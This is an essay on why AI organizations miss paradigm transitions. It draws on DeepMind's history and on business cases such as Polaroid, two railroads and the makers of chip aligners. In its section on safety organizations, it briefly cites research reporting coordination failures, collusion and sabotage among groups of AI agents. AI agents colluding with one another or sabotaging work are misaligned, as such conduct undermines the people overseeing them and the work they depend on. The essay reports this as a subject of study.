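# Why organizations that foresaw one AI transition can miss the next

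## AI transitions, and what it means to forecast or miss one

Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory founded in London in 2010, led the field in game-playing programs, and in 2016 its AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. But the laboratory was slow to see the potential of language models, the neural networks that learn to predict text and now run assistants such as ChatGPT. Why can an organization that was early to one change in AI be late to the next?

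An AI transition is a change in the main method of improving AI systems that is large enough to alter which skills, investments and safety measures matter. An incumbent is an organization that leads or is well established under the current method. Its staff, equipment and reputation suit that method. It also has a mental model, a simplified picture of what causes progress, which it uses to interpret news and choose projects.

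Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, had a definite view of what intelligence requires. Mallaby (2026) reports in *The Infinity Machine* that DeepMind, in its business plan, rejected the hypothesis "that language is intelligence expressed". On this view, a machine had to act in a world, through a robot body or in a game-like simulation, before it could understand anything. The view suited work on games well, and it gave people who held it a reason to expect little from a machine that learned only from text.

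### The sequence of transitions

For much of the field's early history, researchers tried to put knowledge into machines by hand. The expert systems of the 1980s stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, and a separate program applied the rules to each case. One of them, R1, worked out configurations for Digital Equipment Corporation's minicomputers. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts commercial investment at around $1 billion in 1985 alone. The systems were unreliable on cases their rules barely covered, could not learn, and were expensive to write and maintain. Researchers then turned to statistical methods that find patterns in examples, and the scarce input became data instead of experts' time.

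Deep learning, which became the dominant approach around 2012 after a breakthrough in image recognition, carried this further. A neural network consists of layers of simple computing units, and the strength of each connection between units is an adjustable number called a weight or parameter. In training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A deep network learns for itself which features to look for, a task engineers had previously done by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an image network whose first layers come to detect edges and whose deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

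In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards instead of examples. It tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned a reward. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) lists backgammon, Go, chess, poker and StarCraft II among the games in which such programs matched or beat people. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes how AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, was trained. Two copies of a network played 25,000 games against each other, searching through many possible moves before each choice. The network was then trained to pick the moves that the search had found without having to search, and the cycle began again with the stronger network. After 36 hours it surpassed the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. The finished program had a playing-strength rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, so a large part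 of its strength came from computation during the game.

Unlike most of life, games come with a simulator and an unambiguous score. Silver and Sutton, both leading figures in reinforcement learning, accept that its agents never moved from closed problems to open-ended ones.

Large-scale language training offered a way around the problem. The transformer, a network design from 2017, learns which parts of an input bear on one another. During pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest stage, the model adjusts its weights to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. The text itself contains the answers, so nobody has to label it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) showed that much larger models could pick up a task from a few examples. Scaling, or improving a model with more computing power, data and parameters,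 became the main way to make progress. Ord cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the computing power used for pre-training grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. Skill at building game environments lost much of its value, and according to Silver and Sutton, the field largely discarded learning from experience.

A model that has only been pre-trained continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. Developers taught models to answer questions partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and chat assistants soon had hundreds of millions of users. This step changed the market more than any other, even though it changed the underlying method the least.

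Reasoning training followed in 2024 and brought reinforcement learning, which the field had set aside for language models, back to the centre of their development. This training teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers, typically on mathematics or code, where a program can check the result. When OpenAI announced its model o1 that September, it published a chart showing that scores on a hard mathematics test rose with the computing power used for reinforcement learning and with the computing power used for each answer. Sources differ on how far reasoning training has displaced the scaling of pre-training. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, argues that the growth of pre-training "stalled out". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* agrees that gains have come increasingly from later training and from computation at the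 time of use, but says developers still get better results from larger models.

The newest changes concern agents. An AI agent is a model with tools, such as a file editor or a web browser, and software that lets it plan, act, look at the result and try again. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex became major products in 2025, and large teams of agents followed in 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a computer-checked solution to a question about fluid motion that had been open for some 90 years. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that the effort involved 10,000 agents and took 88 hours.

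In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) report that 1,000 agents reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. An earlier team of dozens, directed by a researcher, had needed 11 days. This comparison somewhat overstates the larger team's advantage, since it started with 47 proved lemmas from the earlier work and a list of milestones. Coordinating agents had become a skill worth investing in. Early attempts at the first proof failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project, and more than half of the 100-agent runs on a single shared machine had to stop or restart when memory, disk or processing power ran out.

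### Where the boundaries fall

There is no agreed list of AI transitions. Silver and Sutton divide the history of AI by where the data comes from: simulation, then human writing, then the agent's own experience. TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* places AlphaGo in the era of simulation and GPT-3 at the start of the era of human data. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, divides the history by what developers scale, which was mainly pre-training from 2019 to 2024 and reasoning after that, and treats coding tools as a product of reasoning. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) counts pre-training and the reinforcement learning that follows as one paradigm, and reserves "shift" for something like a wholly new architecture or training procedure. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares the history to an evolutionary tree, in which any two systems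 share an ancestor if you go back far enough.

These choices determine how many transitions an organization has missed. Google DeepMind's record up to August 2026 is again an example. That month, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) described it as playing catch-up for the second time in four years.

| What counts as a transition | Google DeepMind's misses |
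|---|---|
| Only a change as large as deep learning itself | None, since its game programs and language models both use deep learning |
| Pre-training on text, then reasoning | One: text |
| Each occasion on which Google had to catch up, as Nolan counts them | Two: chat and coding agents |
| Text, chat, reasoning and coding agents, each separately | Three: text, chat and coding agents |

The reasoning transition adds no miss in any row, because a specialised version of Google's Gemini reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2025. The facts are the same in every row, but someone looking for organizations that lead once and then stumble can keep subdividing transitions until some appear. A fair test therefore has to set the boundaries between transitions before counting misses.

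The definition above helps somewhat, because it is based on how a change affects skills, investments and safety measures. Reasoning training qualifies as a transition. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has described it as one more thing to scale, and that description may be adequate for a company buying chips. Ord disagrees, because reasoning training moves costs from training to use and weakens rules that rely on the size of a training run. Coding agents also qualify, given how much now depends on tools and coordination, but it is doubtful whether chat does.

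### Predicting, investing and doing well

People who praise an organization's foresight often don't distinguish between predicting a transition, investing in it and benefiting from it, though an organization can do one without the others. Predicting a transition means saying beforehand which method will take over, and preferably when. Investing in it means committing people, money and computing power while the outcome is still uncertain. Benefiting from it means gaining better systems, revenue or influence, which also depends on rivals, costs and timing.

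The direction of an AI transition is easier to predict than its date. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) describes a trend that has recurred for decades, in which learning from data replaces what people had designed by hand, first the rules and then the features. A forecaster who extended that trend would often have been right about the direction but would have had little idea of the year. *From AGI to ASI* describes the effects of true paradigm shifts as nearly impossible to predict, and researchers still disagree about whether language models will remain the main method.

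An organization can believe a forecast and still invest nearly everything in the method that works today. Exploration, which means trying uncertain new approaches, needs the same staff and chips as exploitation, which means refining and using known ones. Favoring the current method is defensible as long as it keeps improving.

Two cases show that these achievements are only loosely connected. In the 1980s Symbolics and Lisp Machine Incorporated expected demand for AI software and invested early in specialised computers to run it, but they did badly as general-purpose workstations with far larger markets overtook their machines. Google, by contrast, briefly took the lead without being early. It reacted to ChatGPT with an internal "code red", and three years later its Gemini 3 outperformed every rival model, by Nolan's account, and pushed OpenAI to declare a code red of its own.

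### Three ways to miss

An organization can fail to see a change. Hassabis told Mallaby that a model trained on the roughly fourteen trillion words of the internet turned out far better than he would have expected. He had thought that words alone could not connect a machine to the physical world, and that human behaviour was too varied for any body of text to cover. He was recalling these doubts after ChatGPT had shown how well such models could work, but his account agrees with the business plan written years before.

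An organization can also see a change and not act. Google's handling of coding in mid-2025 is probably an example. One engineer told Nolan that the company was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat while rivals pulled ahead on coding and agents. The rivals' progress was easy to see, which suggests that Google's failure was more one of priorities than of foresight. Nolan also allows that Google may not have foreseen how much coding ability would matter to consumer products, in which case foresight was part of the problem. The evidence comes largely from unnamed employees, although a Google spokesperson acknowledged that the company needed to improve in coding and agents.

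An organization can also recognize a transition and act on it badly. Teknowledge, IntelliCorp and other specialist firms saw the commercial turn to expert systems and built businesses on it. Their products included "shells", programs for running rules that came without any rules. Most of the cost of an expert system came from collecting the knowledge, so customers wanted systems that already contained it. None of the four firms that Senator names as the most noticeable survives.

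The distinction matters for diagnosis. Better forecasts would have helped Hassabis in 2015 and done nothing for a firm selling empty shells.

### What a miss means for a safety organization

An AI safety organization is a research, evaluation, funding or policy body, or a team inside a laboratory, that works to prevent harm from advanced AI. It misses a transition when its research, its tests or the rules it proposes no longer fit the systems developers are building. A company in that position loses customers, but a safety organization has no such signal and may go on publishing sound work about older systems.

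Tests can go out of date when what they measure changes. An evaluation that records only a model's quick answer will understate what the same model can do with hours of computation, and Ord argues that regulators should no longer accept such a measurement alone. Research programmes face the same risk when systems start to work in groups, because studies of a single model talking to a single user cannot find failures that arise between agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments on groups of its Claude agents, and warns that quirks harmless in one agent might compound across many.

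Regulation provides the most exact illustration. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's law SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶. Both treat training computation as a proxy for capability, which was reasonable while capability came mainly from pre-training. Ord reports that, at current margins, using ten times more computation per answer can improve performance as much as three to ten times more pre-training would. He then imagines a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that uses 10,000 times more computation per answer and performs like one trained with 10²⁷. This requires each tenfold increase in computation per answer to be worth about 5.6 times more training, which is within the reported range. The model would fall below both thresholds but have the abilities of a model above them. *The Inference Gap*, a presentation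 at the machine-learning conference ICML, identifies the same gap in the rules.

The example is near the limit of what the evidence supports, because gains from longer computation often level off after a few orders of magnitude. Ord does not want to abandon the thresholds, since the most capable models will probably still take a great deal of computation to train. The European act already lets regulators designate a model based on its capabilities, so it can adapt more easily than SB 53, which by Ord's reading does not allow this.

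## How cognitive inertia screens out new evidence

Cognitive inertia is the tendency of a mental model to stay the same after the conditions it describes have changed. The mental model behind a computation threshold can outlast its usefulness, as DeepMind's early view of language apparently did.

Some researchers define cognitive inertia more narrowly. Hodgkinson (1997), in *Cognitive Inertia in a Turbulent Market*, applies the term to people who rely so heavily on their mental models that they fail to notice a change until it has seriously damaged their organization's ability to adapt. This definition assumes both that people fail to notice the change and that this harms the organization. Both assumptions need testing, so the wider definition is safer.

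A manager with cognitive inertia has seen a sales figure, or easily could, and interprets it to fit an existing mental model. This differs from ignorance, because a manager who has never seen the figure may change course on seeing it. In Tuck School of Business' *The Business Case For An Open Mind*, the strategy professor Giovanni Gavetti uses "action inertia" for another problem, in which an organization's capabilities stay the same. A single stubborn leader is a smaller problem because it ends when the leader goes, but if the whole organization shares the mental model, a successor may learn it from the same colleagues and reports.

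Cognitive inertia is hardest to distinguish from a justified refusal to react to weak evidence. Most predictions that an established business is about to end are premature, and a firm that reorganized after each of them would waste its money. Suppose managers are 90 percent confident (odds of 9 to 1) that their current method will remain the best. They then receive a piece of news that is twice as likely if the method will be overtaken as if it will remain the best. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, cuts the odds to 9 to 2, or about 82 percent, and they are right to carry on. After three independent pieces of news of the same strength they should be only 53 percent confident, and after four, 36 percent. Managers with cognitive inertia explain each piece away and are still 90 percent confident when the next one arrives. Both kinds of manager carry on after one piece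 of news, so an observer can tell them apart only after several.

### How the screening works

The process usually begins with success. Managers act on a belief, get good results, and take those results as support for the belief. In a growing market, however, the results may be good whatever the managers believe. *Cognitive Change, Strategic Action, and Organizational Renewal* (Barr, Stimpert and Huff, 1992) cites earlier research on failing firms whose weaknesses appeared as much as ten years before bankruptcy. The firms left these weaknesses uncorrected for long periods because business conditions were still favorable.

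Managers then assign people and money to track what they consider important, and nobody tracks the rest. A film manufacturer might know precisely how much film it sells per camera but have no idea how many people look at photographs on a screen.

Promotion also reinforces a firm's existing picture of its business. Kaplan and Henderson, in *Inertia and Incentives*, point out that firms reward much of what employees do through unwritten understandings. For example, an engineer works nights on a project because managers have long recognized and rewarded "the right thing." What managers recognize depends on their picture of the business. People who do well by that standard are likely to be promoted, and will later apply it to others. Changing the standard is difficult even for managers who want to, because in a period of upheaval they don't know what to measure instead, and long-serving staff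 may see the change as a broken promise.

Managers can notice contrary news and still see no need to act because, as Barr and colleagues put it, people tend to interpret an event using their current mental model instead of treating it as a signal to change that model. Managers blame poor sales on a hard winter or dismiss them as a temporary dip, and they assume a rival's product will only suit a niche.

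Managers' mental model also limits the responses they consider. They choose actions that make sense under the old belief, and those actions produce more data about the old business. A film manufacturer that never sells a filmless camera will not learn what one might earn. Managers therefore test the belief less over time and can mistake the absence of bad results for confirmation.

People's beliefs about what kind of company they work for can have a similar effect. Tripsas (2009), in *Technology, Identity, and Inertia Through the Lens of "The Digital Photography Company"*, followed one firm through its whole life and found that members noticed and interpreted events in ways that fitted the firm's identity. Outsiders saw the firm the same way and had built their own routines around that identity, which made it harder for the firm to change.

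### Polaroid

The best-known case is Polaroid's response to digital photography, which *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* (Tripsas and Gavetti, 2000) examines in depth. Edwin Land founded Polaroid in 1937, and in 1947 he presented a process that produced a finished print about a minute after the photographer pressed the shutter.

Polaroid's success left its managers with two beliefs. One was that ambitious, long-term research leads to great products, which create their own markets, so conventional market research is of little use. The other was that the profit in photography comes from film. Polaroid sold its cameras at or below cost and made its money on the film, as a razor company does on blades. Davies's lecture slides from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), *Technology and Strategy*, quote a view from the Tripsas and Gavetti study that all the money was in the film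 and "none of it is in the hardware".

Polaroid's experience supported both beliefs for decades. According to Davies, its sales grew 23 percent a year and its profit 17 percent a year from the late 1940s to the late 1970s. Polaroid spent eight and a half years and $500 million on the SX-70 camera of 1972, and a cheaper model based on it became the world's best-selling camera in the early 1980s. When Kodak entered the instant-photography market in 1976, Polaroid enforced its patents, drove Kodak out and eventually collected $925 million in damages.

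Polaroid was also early to digital imaging. It set up a digital imaging group in 1981 and a microelectronics laboratory in 1986, and by 1989 it was spending more than 40 percent of its research and development budget on the field. Gavetti recounts that the group first tried to build a digital version of the instant camera, with a printer inside. The project, called PIF for "printing in the field", failed because neither the sensors nor the printing was good enough for a consumer product. The group then dropped the printer, and by 1993 it had a working prototype of a consumer camera with about a million pixels, arguably the first.

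This camera used no film, but the digital imaging group regarded it as the future of photography and wanted Polaroid to sell it. Senior managers held to the razor-and-blade model and overruled the group. In the same year, Polaroid sold the microelectronics laboratory to MIT. The camera came out in March 1996 as the PDC-2000, at roughly $3,000 to $5,000, and a European association of photographic journalists chose it as the best digital product of the year. Digitalkameramuseum's *Polaroid PDC-2000* dates the prototype to 1992 and attributes the delay to management and "several other reasons", which it does not list.

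Documents from the period show how the belief directed development. The National's *How Polaroid’s deep faith in research helped lead to its downfall* (2021) reproduces a company flow chart from 1985 in which everything converges on a single grey box labelled "Instant Hard Copy". In a 1991 sheet for shareholders, Polaroid correctly predicted that businesses would convert images into data files and combine them with other computer data, but the picture on the sheet included a Polaroid print and a scanner. Buse observes in *Polaroid into digital* that nothing in the sheet indicated that the technology would make the Polaroid print obsolete.

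Helios, a laser printer for medical images, fit the old belief better than the camera did, presumably because printer owners keep buying something to print on, but it did no better. Polaroid introduced Helios to radiologists in 1989 and began shipping the large-format model in the last quarter of 1995. By then, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the division responsible for it had lost $190 million in one year. Diagnostic Imaging's *Sterling to buy assets of Helios dry-laser program* reports that Polaroid then agreed to sell the manufacturing and marketing rights. Polaroid devoted two-thirds of its research and development budget to digital imaging in 1996, but established products still brought in over 90 percent of its revenue in 1997. The company filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2001.

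Polaroid's managers accepted that electronics would displace much of their chemistry, but they still believed that customers would pay for prints. In 1993 a company spokesman told The Christian Science Monitor, for *Polaroid Waits for Research Payoff*, that photography's share of the business would fall from 95 percent to "not much more than 50 percent" within a decade. InternetNews' *Opal, Onyx Spell Future for Polaroid* shows Gary DiCamillo, chief executive from 1995, still building a strategy on printing. He cited surveys in which only 2 percent of the images people printed were digital, and treated the figure as a sign of an undeveloped market. It could equally have meant that people with digital cameras did not much want prints.

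Other companies in the early digital camera industry also relied on their prior experience when they chose features for customers who had never used the product, according to research by Mary Benner and Mary Tripsas summarized in strategy+business' *The Shaping of New Product Features*.

### Measuring what managers believed

Interviews about past decisions are unreliable because people remember their reasons in light of what happened next. Barr and colleagues avoided this problem by using documents written at the time. They studied two Midwestern American railroads, the Chicago and North Western and the Rock Island, that were similar in size, territory and freight. From 1949 to 1973, railroads' share of traffic among major transporters fell from 58.4 to 38.4 percent while trucking grew. The North Western survived, but the Rock Island sought bankruptcy protection in the mid-1970s and ceased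 to exist.

The researchers turned each of the 50 annual letters to shareholders from the period into a map of causes and effects. If a letter said that freak weather had delayed shipping on the Great Lakes and so reduced ore traffic, the map had an arrow from weather to delay and another from delay to ore. Two coders drew the maps after a trial in which they agreed about 93 percent of the time. A change in the mental model appeared as new concepts, dropped concepts or an arrow whose sign had reversed.

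The two companies' maps were similar at first. In 1951 the weather, the government and the economy accounted for half the concepts in the North Western's and 60 percent of those in the Rock Island's. In 1956 the North Western's map changed, and about seven in ten concepts now concerned productivity, management, costs and the firm's performance. Its managers had connected higher freight rates with higher revenue, but by 1958 they argued that they needed lower rates to compete with trucks and barges. The Rock Island's map did not change in this way until 1964, when the company had nearly run out of money and its property was in bad repair. Its new plan was to merge with a stronger railroad.

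The Rock Island's 1950 letter already contained eight concepts about competition from trucks, airlines, barges and pipelines, although Barr and colleagues had expected the company to be slow to notice the decline. The managers blamed government regulation for seven of the eight. By 1954 they were calling the loss of traffic temporary, and from 1957 to 1961 the letters did not mention competition. The managers had noticed the problem but misinterpreted it, which counts against Hodgkinson's narrower definition, at least for this company.

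Success probably made that interpretation easier to keep. From 1949 to 1953 the Rock Island's operating income was 13 to 19 percent of gross revenue, while the North Western's never reached 8 percent, which gave the North Western more reason to doubt itself.

The North Western seems to have learned where the Rock Island did not, but it also got a new chairman in 1956. Ben Heineman was a corporate lawyer with very little railroad experience, and the changed map may largely reflect what he already thought. But the company's maps had been changing in small ways for six years before he arrived. The Rock Island changed its leader three times in the period and made a major change of strategy with only one of them, so a new leader was not enough to guarantee one.

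The letters are imperfect evidence of what managers believed. Public relations staff may have written parts of them, and managers had reasons to blame the weather in front of shareholders whatever they thought in private. Barr and colleagues also chose the two companies partly because their fates differed, and two cases are too few to establish a rate. The new model did not bring a quick recovery either, since the North Western's operating income was zero in both 1960 and 1962. Barr and colleagues also warn against the opposite mistake, in which managers rethink their whole strategy over a problem that a routine response would have solved.

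Hodgkinson studied many more people over a much shorter time. He asked British estate agents to describe their own firm and its competitors on a number of dimensions. He used a modified repertory grid, a technique for drawing out how a person compares the items in a set, as he also did in his doctoral thesis, *Strategic cognition in a mature industry* (1993). At the onset of the recession in the property market, 208 people from 58 firms completed the questionnaire. Between 12 and 18 months later, with the recession deeply established, 114 of them from 41 firms completed it again. Their views had remained highly stable, both individually and as a group.

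The findings are entirely consistent with cognitive inertia, as Hodgkinson says, but they are also consistent with respondents having judged the market correctly. The questionnaire was about how firms compare with one another, and a slump that hurts every estate agent may leave their rankings by size and price unchanged. Ruling this out would require an independent measure of how far the firms' actual positions had moved. Almost half of the original respondents are also missing from the second round, and people whose firms had closed or laid them off may have had the most reason to change their minds.

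Hodgkinson shows that mental models can stay stable across a whole industry during a downturn, and Barr and colleagues show how one group of managers explained away a change they had seen.

### Did the belief cause the failure?

Writers on Polaroid often move quickly from the fact that managers held an old belief to the claim that the belief ruined the company. Set out in full, the argument needs four premises:

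1. Polaroid's senior managers believed that the profit in photography comes from film and prints.
2. By the early 1990s the belief was wrong, and they had enough evidence to know it.
3. They held back the digital camera because of the belief.
4. If they had sold the camera sooner, Polaroid would have survived.

The managers' own words and the company's documents leave little doubt that they held the belief, but it may not have been clearly wrong at the time. In 1993 photography still made up 95 percent of the business, and film paid for the digital projects. Zelten (2002), an engineer who had worked on Polaroid's digital cameras, found in the master's thesis *Digital Photography and the Dynamics of Technology Innovation* that the top four sellers of digital cameras in early 2000 came from four different industries: film, cameras, printers and consumer electronics. Selling consumables remained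 a workable business, since a printer company can do very well selling ink and paper. But Polaroid wrongly assumed that buyers of digital cameras would want its instant prints.

Gavetti's account supports the claim that the belief held back the camera, but the belief can't explain all of Polaroid's slowness. Helios had no obvious conflict with the razor-and-blade model, yet six years passed between its introduction and shipments of the large-format printer. The Nation's *The Afterlife of Polaroid* attributes the slowness to the company's habit of exhaustive research, which had once been its strength. Barr and Huff (1997), reviewing research on why firms respond to change at different times, list existing commitments, spare resources that cushion a firm against bad news, and standard operating procedures. Any of these could delay a product even if its managers believed in it.

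The claim that an earlier digital camera would have saved Polaroid is the weakest part of the argument. Kodak also went bankrupt, although *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova, 2023) found limited evidence of inertia there. A digital camera from Polaroid in 1993 would have been expensive, and it would soon have competed with products from electronics companies that had far more experience of low-cost mass production. The belief steered Polaroid's digital work towards printing and helped to delay its camera, but nobody has shown that the company would have survived without that belief.

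There is also the question of why managers held the belief. They may have held it because it suited them. Zelten writes that film generated the cash for his own projects, and that others at Polaroid often saw him and his colleagues as an "unwelcome representation of the threat to come". Someone whose budget and standing depend on film has good reason to find the case for film convincing. Or the managers may simply have made a reasonable judgment that turned out badly. These explanations lead one to expect different evidence:

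| Explanation | Managers' private forecasts | Effect of paying managers for digital sales | Informed outsiders with the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive inertia | Match their public statements and keep missing in the same direction | Little change in belief | Disagree with the managers |
| Self-interest | Gloomier about the old business than their public statements | Belief moves with the pay | Disagree with the managers |
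| Reasonable judgment | Match their public statements and miss in both directions | Little change in belief | Mostly agree with the managers |

The division is less clear than the table suggests, because people can sincerely come to believe what it pays them to believe, and their private forecasts will then match their public ones. Kaplan and Henderson go further and argue that beliefs and incentives develop together. A firm rewards what its managers think is valuable, and employees learn from those rewards what to value. On this view, there may be no answer to whether a manager acted from belief or self-interest.

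The evidence from Polaroid is thin but suggestive. Zelten finished his thesis a few months after the bankruptcy. He had always worked in electronic imaging and had never designed a traditional camera or film, so he had little to gain from protecting film. Yet he concluded that digital photography would not fully replace it. His adviser joked that the thesis read like a defender's view of digital photography, and Zelten accepted that his background in the photography industry had biased him. This looks more like a belief he absorbed from his surroundings than one he held out of self-interest. The company's public forecast of 1993 also fits badly with the idea that managers were concealing what they knew about film. The possibility that the company's view was a reasonable judgment is harder to dismiss for 1993 than for the end of the decade, when more evidence had accumulated.

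Comparing many firms is a better way to separate the causes. In *Cognition, capabilities, and incentives*, Kaplan (2008) followed 71 communications companies through the arrival of fiber optics. She found that chief executives' beliefs, their firms' capabilities and their firms' incentives were each separately associated with later investment in optical technology. Beliefs in that industry therefore did not simply reflect incentives. But Kaplan measured investment, so her findings may not explain the case of Polaroid, which had invested heavily in digital imaging for more than a decade.

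## Knowing the parts but not how they fit together

Polaroid's managers could state their belief about film, so their colleagues could argue with it. But organizations also know things about their products that nobody states. This knowledge lies in who talks to whom, which measurements engineers check and what they try first when something goes wrong. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, argue that this unstated knowledge can make an established firm fail at a change that looks minor.

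Xerox invented the core technologies of the plain-paper copier. When rivals brought out smaller and more reliable copiers in the mid-1970s, Xerox took almost eight years to introduce a competitive one and lost half its market share in that time. RCA's engineers built a prototype portable transistor radio in the mid-1950s, but the company saw little reason to pursue it. Sony entered the American market with such a radio, and for many years it made its radios with technology licensed from RCA.

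### Four kinds of innovation

Henderson and Clark separate a product's components from its architecture, meaning the way the components work together. Each component does a defined job and embodies a basic design concept, such as using an electric motor to turn a fan. Component knowledge is knowledge of those concepts and of how to carry them out. Architectural knowledge is knowledge of how the parts interact. An innovation can overturn one kind of knowledge, both or neither:

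| | Links between parts stay the same | Links between parts change |
|---|---|---|
| **Basic concepts stay the same** | Incremental: a better blade for a ceiling fan | Architectural: a portable fan |
| **Basic concepts change** | Modular: a digital telephone dial in place of an analog one | Radical: central air conditioning |

A company that makes large ceiling fans, with the motor hidden and insulated against noise, would know that it had to learn about compressors and refrigerants before it could make central air conditioners. A portable fan has a blade, a motor and a control system, all of which the company understands well. But its motor sits in the room beside the blade, so motor size, blade size and airflow affect one another in new ways. Even the weight of the housing may affect how well the blade works in a device this small. The company's experts are still right about each part,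 but some of what they know about how the parts work together no longer applies.

The four kinds of innovation differ by degree. An architectural innovation often begins when a change to one part, such as its size, creates new interactions with the other parts. Reasoning training, which combined language models with reinforcement learning, may be an example.

### Where the old design is stored

When a technology is new, firms try many arrangements. Early cars ran on gasoline, electricity or steam, and some had tillers instead of steering wheels. Eventually most firms settle on one arrangement, a "dominant design", and compete by improving its parts. Engineers no longer ask whether a car should run on gasoline each time they design one. Because the architecture has stopped changing, firms can build their knowledge of it into routines.

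Some of these routines are communication channels. A fan company that knows the motor and blade affect each other may put the teams that design them under one supervisor and have them meet every week. Other routines filter information. The controller's designers learn that they need to know the motor's torque and power but almost nothing about its materials, so they stop paying attention to them. Habits of problem solving also reflect the old design. If engineers have often made fans quieter by adjusting the motor and housing together, they will look there first the next time a fan is noisy. These routines save time because nobody has to think about them.

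When the company starts work on a portable fan, the motor and blade designers continue their weekly meetings. They may now be discussing the wrong things, but they might not find out until the fan fails. Missing knowledge is easier to notice when an innovation is radical, since a firm with no refrigeration engineers knows it lacks that expertise.

In the 1970s, engineers at one carmaker used their normal methods to design a hood from a new, stronger steel that allowed thinner panels. In tests, the hoods vibrated with the engine. The engineers then discovered that nobody knew quite why their methods worked well for ordinary steel.

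An established firm that recognizes the change still has to work out which channels, filters and habits to replace while it keeps using the rest. Even a new chief executive who rejects the old mental model on the first day inherits the meetings and test procedures built around it. A new firm must also learn the new architecture, but it can organize itself around that architecture from the start.

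### Four changes in the machines that print chips

Henderson and Clark tested the idea on photolithographic aligners, the machines that print circuit patterns on chips. A chipmaker coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called resist and shines light onto it through a patterned mask. The light alters the exposed resist so that the chipmaker can strip it away, leaving a pattern to guide the next step. In the 1980s a chip needed up to twenty rounds of this, each lined up precisely with the one before. The aligner positions the mask and wafer, holds them still and exposes the resist.

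The first commercial machines, contact aligners, pressed the mask against the wafer, which could damage the mask or contaminate the wafer. Proximity aligners left a small gap between the two, but this made the shadow blurrier. Scanning projection aligners used mirrors to project the mask's image across the wafer. Steppers projected it through a lens onto one area at a time. A second generation of steppers had larger lenses and aligned each area separately. All these machines relied on the same basic concepts: a light source, a mask, an optical alignment system and a mechanism to hold everything in place, whereas printing with X-rays or electron beams would have been a radical change.

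In a two-year study, Henderson and Clark collected research costs and sales for every development project from 1962 to 1986, starting when work on the first commercial product began. They interviewed more than a hundred people, including at least one member of each project team where they could, and sent written histories back to the participants for correction. The shares below are of total inflation-adjusted sales over the whole period.

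| Generation | Largest seller | Share of the previous generation's largest seller |
|---|---|---|
| Contact aligners | Cobilt, 44% | – |
| Proximity aligners | Canon, 67% | Cobilt, none listed |
| Scanning projection aligners | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First-generation steppers | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
| Second-generation steppers | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

Henderson and Clark caution that all these products were still on sale, so the shares could change, especially for second-generation steppers, which were at an early stage in 1986. The table also makes the succession look tidier than it was. Perkin-Elmer did not take the lead from Canon, because Canon's proximity aligner caught on only in the late 1970s, when Perkin-Elmer was already the industry's largest firm.

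Even so, no firm came first twice. In nearly every case the established firm spent heavily on the next generation but had very little success with it, so lack of investment does not explain the pattern.

### Kasper and the gap

Kasper Instruments was a small, profitable firm that supplied about half the market for contact aligners in 1973. Its designers were good, and in five years they had reduced the smallest feature their machines could print from fifteen microns (thousandths of a millimeter) to five. In 1973 Kasper introduced the first contact aligner that could work in proximity mode. Nearly half the machines it sold from 1974 onward could run in this mode, but customers rarely used it. Sales fell steadily, and Kasper left the industry in 1981.

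The problem was the gap-setting mechanism, which holds the mask away from the wafer. The mask and wafer must be parallel during exposure, or the image suffers. In a contact aligner this is fairly easy because the two surfaces are touching. The mechanism separates them only while the operator lines them up, so its accuracy hardly matters. In a proximity aligner the mechanism has to hold the mask at exactly the right height and parallel to the wafer throughout the exposure, with no contact to guide it. Its accuracy then depends as much on how it connects to the rest of the machine as on its own design. Kasper treated the proximity aligner as a routine addition to its product line and modified the old mechanism only slightly.

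Customers complained about accuracy. A misaligned pattern could come from an unsteady gap or wafer distortion during other manufacturing steps. In Kasper's experience with contact aligners, those other steps had been the main cause, so the company blamed them again and spent very little time on the mechanism. Nobody thought to question the old rule for interpreting complaints because it had worked well.

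A team at Kasper examined Canon's proximity aligner and concluded that it was a copy of Kasper's own. The two machines looked similar and had the same components. The team missed the main improvement, a redesigned gap mechanism, because it judged Canon's machine by criteria developed for contact aligners, under which the redesign was unimportant.

Problems at Kasper's suppliers probably don't explain this failure. Adner and Kapoor (2008), in *Value Creation in Innovation Ecosystems*, counted trade-journal discussions of technical problems with the light sources, lenses, masks and resists needed for nine generations of these machines. They found none for proximity aligners. The difficulty was in the machine itself, where Kasper should have had the advantage.

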